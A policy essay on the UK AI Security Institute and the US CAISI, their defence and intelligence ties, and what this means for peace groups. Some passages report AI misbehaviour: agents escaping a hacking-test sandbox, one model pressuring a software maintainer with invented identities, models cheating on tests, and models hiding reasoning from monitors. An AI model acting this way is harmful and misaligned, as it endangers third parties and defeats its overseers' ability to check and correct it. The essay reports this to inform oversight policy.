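A numerical threshold does not necessarily protect anyone. In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly allowed up to 15 or 20 civilians to be killed in an attack on a single junior militant. Khlaaf and West would reply that an army should not choose such a number by itself, and that the number must be lawful. But a legislature could have chosen the same number, and the people in danger would have had no vote.

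Nuclear safety methods are seriously difficult to apply to war because risk and benefit can fall on different people. Starr proposed that people living near a reactor should receive compensating benefits because they bore most of the risk, but people living under a foreign army's drones get nothing in return. International humanitarian law gives them some protection whatever the army's own voters want, but its rule of proportionality doesn't set a numerical limit on civilian harm. Khlaaf and West ask "to whom safety is afforded" and leave the answer to future deliberation.

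Whether reliability would satisfy anti-militarists therefore depends on what the system is for. Reliability would remove most of the reasons to object to software that shoots down incoming missiles, where the main danger is that it misses its target or hits an airliner, and it would weaken the objection that targeting software mistakes civilians for fighters. It would not change the surveillance that supplies the targeting data, and it could strengthen the worry that AI makes war easier to start and continue, because governments can more easily justify a weapon that experts have certified.

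More reliable targeting would not necessarily save civilians either. An army that attacks far more targets would kill far more people on purpose, and it can also kill more by mistake even though each strike is less likely to be wrong, as in the earlier example of software that halved its error rate.

For now, both groups could support strict standards. Khlaaf and West believe that established safety principles would rule out many AI systems for military use, so enforcing those principles would prevent the use of some weapons that WILPF opposes. But this depends on the systems remaining unreliable. Khlaaf and West wrote in 2025 that the networks behind today's models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. That claim was too strong even then, and the models have improved greatly since. If a targeting system eventually met every standard, Khlaaf and West would have little reason to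 oppose it, and peace groups would have to ask governments to give up a weapon that a public authority had declared safe.

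## How Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

In November 2023 Britain opened the AI Safety Institute, the first government body set up with the expertise to test AI systems and judge them for itself. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Some critics saw a public safety body turning into a national security one, although the institute had had advisers from the intelligence world from the start and kept studying most of the same dangers.

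### What Peter Kyle announced

Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. He explained it ten days later in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). The institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. It would not concentrate on freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which Kyle said other parts of his department handled.

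The government presented the renaming as both a new start and a continuation. It announced in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that national security and protection from crime would that day "become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI. But in the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

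It is similarly unclear when the institute began working with Dstl. The press release said that the institute "will also partner" with the laboratory, as if this were new. But Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, that the institute's scientists already "collaborate closely" with Dstl and were assessing "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning scientific skills that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. The work was therefore under way by 24 February 2025, though Kyle did not say when it began.

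### What the institute inherited

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in the science ministry in 2023. In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members of its advisory board. Three worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were two AI researchers, a doctor and the prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit. When the taskforce became the institute, the board moved with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

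At least one of the taskforce's partners also had a military background. Advai (2023), a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, said it had grown out of Ministry of Defence contracts. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), the science ministry's founding paper, set out plans to draw on the expertise of "the defence and national security community".

The renaming made the institute's ties to defence and intelligence more prominent but didn't create them, although the Home Office team was new. Another tie came later, when Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became interim director, as the online encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* notes. That post gives a former intelligence official much more influence than a seat on the advisory board would, but it doesn't mean that GCHQ controls the institute.

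### Why the government wanted these partners

DSIT's main reason in 2023 was that only governments can test for some dangers, because the tests "require access to very sensitive knowledge". For example, to test whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent, the testers have to know which steps amateurs usually get wrong and whether the chatbot's answers are correct. This knowledge is sensitive because a full set of correct answers would be a recipe for the weapon. Michelle Donelan, Kyle's predecessor, added in a letter published by the UK Parliament that such tests could have legal consequences for private organisations.

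Kyle also told Onwurah that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly been improving for 18 months. In his statement he gave an economic reason as well, that Britain couldn't benefit from AI without reducing its risks. He also used a mild version of the race narrative, calling on the democratic world to rally together "to maintain our leadership in AI".

The case for using the state's experts is convincing for weapons and cyberattacks, because a civilian institute without them would either test badly or have to build up its own dangerous knowledge. But this doesn't explain why the institute shouldn't examine how Britain's own armed forces use AI. Dstl would be an awkward partner, since it belongs to the Ministry of Defence, whose systems the institute would be judging.

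Kyle's announcement has some features of securitization. He presented AI as a threat to the nation, and the institute keeps part of its work secret. But he asked for no emergency powers and promised to keep Parliament informed. The institute is not a regulator, and companies voluntarily let it test their models.

### Which harms left the remit

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak promised that the institute would explore every risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* recalled this promise when Kyle changed the name. The table compares the founding paper with Kyle's announcement and the AI Security Institute's May 2025 plans, set out in *Our Research Agenda*.

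| Harm | Plans in 2023 | Plans in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Loss of control over AI | Included | Included |
| Manipulation of people by AI | Included | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded |
| Loss of privacy | Included | No research area of its own |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Included |
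| Overreliance on AI and disruption of jobs | Not an early testing priority | Included |
| Harm that armed forces do with AI | Not named | Not named |

Freedom of speech is not in the table because the founding paper had never made it a subject of research.

Michael Birtwistle, associate director of Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's remit, as Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He accepted that dealing with national security risks was an essential duty of government, and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he feared that the AI Security Institute might now address only a much narrower set of risks, and asked who would look at AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. In the United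 States, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) also warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus".

Birtwistle was right about bias, but his wider fear has mostly not come true. The 2025 agenda added a programme on "societal resilience", which covers overreliance on AI, unreliable advice that damages people's health, and labour market disruption. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it set up the societal resilience team partly because chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm. It has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters and how the wording of a question affects how much a model flatters the user. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) even describes the renaming as broadening the mandate.

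The institute may never have done much work on bias anyway. In October 2023 the taskforce announced that it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms. The following February, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that she and the institute would find "other ways of collaborating". He still listed societal impacts among the institute's four areas of testing, but his description of them didn't mention bias. The titles on the institute's blog, which go back to that month, don't mention it either. A post can discuss bias without naming it in the title, but the titles suggest that Kyle described the institute's actual work fairly accurately and that Sunak had promised more than it was doing.

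Kyle said his department would deal with bias by other means, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on discrimination in AI. In July 2026 the government split the department's functions among other ministries and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigns online safety and disinformation to the culture ministry but doesn't mention bias in AI. Work on bias may be continuing, but it is no longer clear which minister is responsible for it.

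For the peace groups, the last row of the table matters more than the one on bias. If the Ministry of Defence bought targeting software that often mistook men from one ethnic group for fighters, the institute's current remit would exclude the software's bias, and its published plans have never covered military use. Restoring bias to the remit wouldn't by itself extend it to the armed forces, and WILPF would object to the software in any case.

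### AI Now's partial welcome

Writing for the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf (2025) responded mainly to the partnership with Dstl, which she took as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of advanced AI in defence and national security. She welcomed indications that the AI Security Institute might investigate the security flaws described in *Mind the Gap*, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted independent evaluation of the kind used for safety-critical equipment, insulated from industry partnerships.

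Khlaaf seems to have expected more than the government had offered. Kyle wrote about the danger of other people misusing AI and of AI getting out of control, but he did not say that the institute would check systems for the armed forces. If it doesn't, there will be no risk of a superficial test, but the institute also won't provide the serious one she wanted.

Her warning about a clean chit still makes sense, because an official could easily mistake a reassuring result on one capability for approval of a military use. The institute doesn't issue certificates, and DSIT said in 2023 that the aim was not to designate any system as "safe". The institute also has no power to set the limits on acceptable risk that Khlaaf and West want public bodies to decide. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it offered to help companies develop common standards but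 said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

The demand for independence from industry is harder to meet. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. Another government unit had arranged that deal, but the institute relies on companies like Anthropic for early access to their models, and a company that disliked the institute's findings could stop cooperating.

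The institute has published unwelcome results despite that dependence. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. These are reasons to trust the institute, although outsiders can't know what it has chosen not to publish.

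The groups whose objections to the renaming attracted notice worked on AI policy and public information. Less than two months later, WILPF and ICRAC sent submissions to the UN that did not criticise the institute's defence ties.

### An accident in the institute's own testing

An accident at the institute in July 2026 bears on both complaints, that its tests might be superficial and that its remit had become too narrow. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what they found.

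The institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to put malicious code into a public software project, researched the project's maintainers, and invented identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

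One of the ten runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine involved Mythos 5, which therefore misbehaved in about 21% of its 43 runs. That rate isn't a good estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere, because the institute had turned off safeguards against hacking and the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

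The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, it had set up the task wrongly, so that the task appeared impossible to complete within the rules. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Khlaaf criticised OpenAI that summer for rather similar failures in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The institute uses methods from nuclear and aviation safety, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. It should have applied the same care to this test.

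The AI Security Institute stopped its riskiest hacking tests, limited internet access, and added live monitoring. It was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, had helped with the repairs, so in this case a tie to an intelligence agency made the institute's work safer.

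In October the institute published another study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Researchers replayed the scenario and found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real and unrelated person. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that new models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their visible reasoning reveals. Both changes make it harder for people or other AI systems to catch a model that is about to do something wrong. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening faster than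 the researchers had expected.

This research is hard to reconcile with the idea that "security" now means only protection from enemies and criminals. Nobody was trying to misuse Mythos 5 when it attacked the software project. The AI Security Institute's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* also looked beyond misuse. It reported that success in tests of whether models can copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though there was no evidence yet of models trying to do so spontaneously.

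The grants also support research on control. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the first fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each, and its aims included protecting critical industries and "oversight and control" of highly capable systems. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 alignment projects, in a programme whose total funding from the institute and its partners had reached £27 million.

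### Has its work helped the armed forces?

A partnership with a defence laboratory doesn't show that the institute has approved or improved a military system. Better evidence would be a Ministry of Defence decision to buy a system based on the institute's tests, or a project to adapt a model for soldiers. The institute's research agenda describes nothing like this, and none of its blog titles up to late October 2026 concerns a military system.

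That evidence is limited because the institute doesn't publish everything. The agenda leaves out the details of the institute's research on dual-use science, which Kyle said it works on with Dstl. The public documents don't make clear whether Dstl only helps write and mark questions about dangerous chemicals or also learns things from the results that are useful to the armed forces.

In 2026 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre shared advice on how people who defend computer networks against hackers can use advanced AI. This is the nearest published example of practical help for a security agency's work. Armed forces also have networks to protect, but this is very different from helping them find people to kill.

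Research on attacks could be useful to the military in other ways. To find out what a model can do when experts use it, the institute builds AI agents that perform as well as possible on hacking tests. It shares findings with "national security partners" and the US government. If it found that a model could break into a company's network, the company's defenders could use that finding to prepare, but a military hacking unit could also use it to choose a model. There is no public evidence that a British unit has used the results this way, but one could do so even if the institute did no work on weapons.

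The tests can also reinforce the race narrative. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. Defenders need to know how dangerous a widely available model is, but politicians can cite the same result as evidence that the United States is ahead or that its lead is shrinking.

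The Commons committee Kyle wrote to could ask ministers which results go to the Ministry of Defence and whether the ministry relies on them when it buys AI. Ministers could answer both questions without revealing anything about how to make a nerve agent.

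## The US AI Safety Institute and its defence partners

The US Commerce Department created its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 20 November 2024, the institute formed a taskforce with the Pentagon and other agencies to test AI models together. The tie to defence therefore began under Joe Biden, two months before the second Trump administration and about four months before the instructions to partner scientists that Acheson regretted.

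The institute chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members. The Pentagon's members included its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks. Other members included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency (CISA), and the National Institutes of Health.

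Most of the taskforce's subjects were familiar, such as nuclear, chemical and biological security and cyberattacks. But NIST also listed "conventional military capabilities", which the British institute's published plans have never covered. NIST didn't explain the phrase, which could mean checking whether a chatbot would help a hostile army design a better missile, or finding out what a model could do for American forces. NIST said it wanted to stop adversaries from misusing American technology, which points to the first meaning. It also wanted to maintain American leadership in AI, so the second is possible too.

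When TRAINS began, it was unclear whether the institute would outlast Biden's presidency, because Donald Trump planned to repeal the order behind it, as Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted. The institute survived, and in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him complaining that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", then promising that the centre would keep commercial AI secure by "our national security standards". The centre's national security work may have helped it survive, since this was the part of "safety" that the new administration also wanted. By May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies.

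In the autumn of 2026 the centre acquired a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### What the centre tests

By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That day, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, because testers cannot measure what a model knows about nerve agents, for example, if it refuses to discuss them. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

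According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March, the centre measures general abilities such as mathematics and programming, and coordinates tests of skills in hacking, chemistry and biology. It also built a replica of an office's email and documents, with thousands of realistic files, to test whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent working there, and published the code for the test. Another study looked at how agents cheat on evaluations. Much of this is ordinary safety research that could benefit any office worker who uses an AI assistant.

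The centre's five areas of focus include tracking "strategic competition" between the US and China and helping American AI win acceptance abroad. It runs "rapid-fire" evaluations of new Chinese models, and one of its reports found that DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

A body with both jobs has a motive to look harder for faults in Chinese models than in American ones. Its choice of what to publish can mislead people even if the tests are fair. The centre has published its evaluations of DeepSeek, but its agreements with American developers provide for sharing results confidentially. If models from both countries had equally serious faults, people who read only the published reports would still think the Chinese ones were worse. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised the reports for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd (2026), in *CAISI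 Letter*).

### When a danger is also a use

According to NIST's slides, one goal of TRAINS is to distribute findings to partners in the national security community "for use in their mission space". As with the British institute's results, a finding that helps CISA defend civilian networks can also help an agency that breaks into foreign networks choose a model and decide where to aim it. Testers need a version of the model without safeguards, which such an agency would also prefer.

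Keeping flaws secret can leave the public less safe. Suppose testers find 100 flaws and an agency keeps five secret so it can spy on rivals. If criminals have a one-in-five chance of independently discovering each of those five within a year, they will on average find one that a hospital or bank could have repaired.

The AI Now Institute objects that outsiders couldn't detect any of this. It quotes Aya Ibrahim, one of its senior fellows, as saying that if governments were using harmful capabilities that companies had built or tested, "we wouldn't know".

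The best-known case of a model serving both purposes is Anthropic's Mythos. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (Defense One, 2026). By August the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to probe the defences of American military networks and to test how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. According to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to help it use the model, though nobody had confirmed that it was carrying out attacks.

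A warning about a model can quickly become a reason to use it, as Mythos shows. But the NSA had its own dealings with Anthropic, and no public evidence links a finding from the civilian centre to a spying operation. The agency could also have learned that Mythos was good at hacking from Anthropic's announcement. Ending the centre's reports to the NSA would therefore have changed little in this case, though it would matter more for a model whose abilities only the testers knew about.

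In May, American officials described a classified contract that would let the NSA continue using Anthropic's products. The contract would omit the "any lawful use" language that had caused the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and would keep the model away from Americans' data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That restriction would not protect the people abroad whom WILPF worries about.

### What the June order changed

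On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the NSA the main role in judging new models. The order required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified way of testing how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

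The order gives the commerce secretary only a consulting role, through NIST's director, and doesn't name the centre. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes from a draft in May: Commerce was added to the consultation, and the government's period of access was cut from 90 days to 30.

The classified tests cover only hacking. A model that helped people make pathogens but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although the centre could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, and warns of gaps if large developers decline to take part.

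A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which said some officials thought the order was giving a new group the work the centre already did. Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. He also called the NSA's expertise critical and wanted it to work with the centre, so he was objecting to the secrecy and not to the NSA's involvement.

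The White House also kept the framework for the voluntary reviews from the public. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared officials were quietly deciding which companies would get a head start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its errors. Khlaaf and West had made a similar complaint about AI companies that choose their own risk thresholds.

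The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Those centres take no money from the developers they would assess, and a second opinion would be useful. However, they already work for the Defense Department, so using them would make testing more independent of the AI industry but no more independent of the armed forces.

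ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that by November the civilian centre had $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no new published research, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre does still publish methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that a person gets from AI. Such methods are useful to other testers, but people who want to know whether a particular model is dangerous need the test results.

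### "Access to all the models"

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would take advantage of it, but he didn't say what kind of access he meant. Defense One points out that the NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government computers, or use one to test the security of classified networks. Only the last is a safety test. In a presidential memorandum signed three days after the order, Trump also told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

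The NSA is therefore both an examiner of these models and a customer for them. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model it receives early. The framework is secret, so the public can't tell whether those limits stop the NSA from spying with a model a company submitted for testing.

There is also evidence that the NSA uses its position to hold AI back. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the civilian centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, though it isn't clear that all of them did. In early December the NSA publicly urged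 organisations to upgrade their encryption.

The NSA's public warning and the officials' request for a pause are both awkward for the critics. Breaking codes is one of the NSA's jobs, so the critics would expect it to keep such a discovery to itself. They also say that treating AI as a matter of national security hides the option of slowing down, but here it led officials to ask for a pause. The critics can answer that the officials were partly afraid that China would steal the work, and that nobody outside the NSA knows what else it learned.

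The secrecy also makes this a clearer example of securitization than anything in Britain. The order explicitly disclaims any power to make companies seek approval, yet the administration has reportedly held back models without a law or a public explanation. A peace group might welcome a particular pause, but it has no way to ask for another or to find out whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker.

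### AI Forge

The centre also helps to run AI Forge, a research programme that the administration's AI Action Plan called for, with the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. University teams get access to powerful computers and leading models, and work on understanding why models behave as they do, keeping them under control, and protecting them from attack. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants, draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

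AI safety researchers would choose much the same problems. DARPA chose them because AI is entering "warfighting functions", where it may have to act faster than people can supervise it in the usual way. ICRAC thinks armed forces shouldn't use AI like that in the first place.

Some of the research would help everybody. One challenge is to build a secure sandbox for an AI agent that may be untrustworthy, and a good sandbox might have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. DARPA also concedes part of Khlaaf's case. The guide says that guaranteeing the integrity of training data from the internet is probably "intractable". It also asks for evidence strong enough to support an "assurance case", which is close to the safety case that Khlaaf and West want.

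DARPA wants systems that continue to learn in the field, although an enemy could feed them false data and slowly corrupt them. In the guide, DARPA "takes the position" before the research begins that the benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to solve the resulting "profound security vulnerabilities". This resembles the "one small problem" habit that Widder and colleagues noticed in earlier calls for research. By Starr's standard, DARPA should estimate the risk before deciding to accept it.

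Even if methods for controlling AI succeed, they pose a problem for the peace groups, because methods that are valuable in a hospital also remove one of a general's reasons for keeping AI out of a weapon. Refusing to do the research would not prevent this unless civilian researchers also stopped publishing theirs. Critics would probably achieve more by asking who sets the programme's priorities, because "mission-relevant" tests take up the time of researchers who might otherwise study something else.

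### Do safety tests need security agencies?

Supporters of these ties argue, as the British government also did, that testers need people who know whether a chatbot's answers about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons are right. This is a good argument, because a civilian office without such colleagues might pass a dangerous model if its staff couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

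The second argument is that a small civilian office can't do the job alone. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models in this way, and tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters. The centre's $10 million is less than 0.1% of the $13.4 billion that Varella reported for military AI.

But the government chose to keep the office small. Britain's institute, also a civilian body, has about eight times as much money, according to the Associated Press. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the Trump administration has also cut CISA's staff by a third. If a government underfunds and understaffs its civilian agencies, the military one will naturally be the only one able to do the work.

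Authority is an even weaker reason, because the June order gave the NSA no legal power to block a model. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, did use such a power that month, when it relied on export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The administration later lifted the restriction. The Brennan Center criticises the decision as unpredictable and vaguely justified, so a civilian agency can act just as arbitrarily as a military one.

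The argument from expertise also covers only some tests, and only parts of those.

| Test | What needs to stay secret | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Questions and correct answers | Method, number of trials, overall result |
| Hacking | Unrepaired flaws, details of government networks | Method, score, flaws once repaired |
| Hijacking of AI agents | Attacks that still work on products in use | Method, score, most of the code |
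| Cheating and evasion of oversight | Questions that models might learn in advance | Almost everything else |
| Bias and political slant | Questions that models might learn in advance | Almost everything else |
| Choosing military targets | Intelligence sources, current targets | Error rates, time for review, rules on civilian harm |

A chemistry test that the centre developed with the company Scale AI shows that this division can work. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale announced it in October and reported that models got about half of the questions right, and the best about 67%. It also found that models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The questions stayed private, partly because a model that had seen them in training would get a misleadingly high score (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark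 through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The test was not independent of the defence industry, however, since Scale is itself a defence contractor.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, makes the same distinction about the NSA's reviews. He told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that there may be good reasons to classify the test, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Semafor notes that the government doesn't approve medicines by secret methods, but suspects that officials were hiding the framework mainly because it didn't contain much yet.

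The administration has also considered having the military run tests that require no military knowledge. In May it was weighing a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test AI models that federal, state and local governments use (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026)). A city that wants a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits needs to know whether the answers are right and whether residents' data are secure, and a weapons laboratory has no special expertise in checking either.

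A civilian body could borrow a nuclear scientist to assess a model's answers and still decide for itself whether the model should be released. Needing the scientist's expertise doesn't mean the scientist's employer should make that decision or receive the findings for other purposes.

The last row of the table matters most to ICRAC and WILPF. Security agencies' knowledge is most necessary there, because only the armed forces have the records of who died and why, but the agencies' independence is also most doubtful. The centre's slides mention national security tests in hacking, chemistry and biology, but none of targeting. Nobody has said publicly that TRAINS has tested a targeting system under the heading of "conventional military capabilities".

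### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for a stronger civilian regulator by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, whereas Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

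Any of these would give a civilian body more power than it has now. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting models currently has little influence over what happens. A statutory regulator would have to answer to Congress for its decisions, and companies could challenge them in court. Such oversight and legal challenges are difficult when an intelligence agency applies pressure in private.

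Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department would not by itself loosen the tie to defence. The existing centre has always been part of that department, yet it founded and chairs TRAINS and sends findings to the security agencies. A larger successor would still need people who understand nuclear weapons, and would probably borrow them from the same places. It would also have more findings to pass on, because developers could no longer refuse to be tested. The NSA would keep its role under the June order unless Congress or the president removed it.

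Licensing AI developers would not control what armies do either. A regulator could find a model safe to release, and the Pentagon could then use it to draw up lists of people to attack. To prevent that, Congress would have to write rules for the Pentagon as well as the companies.

Congress could weaken the link more directly by barring security agencies from using any model or finding they obtained through safety testing for their own operations. The effect would be limited, because the NSA could still buy most models once they were on sale. But the agency would lose its head start, and it would have to negotiate openly for versions without safeguards instead of receiving them as an examiner.
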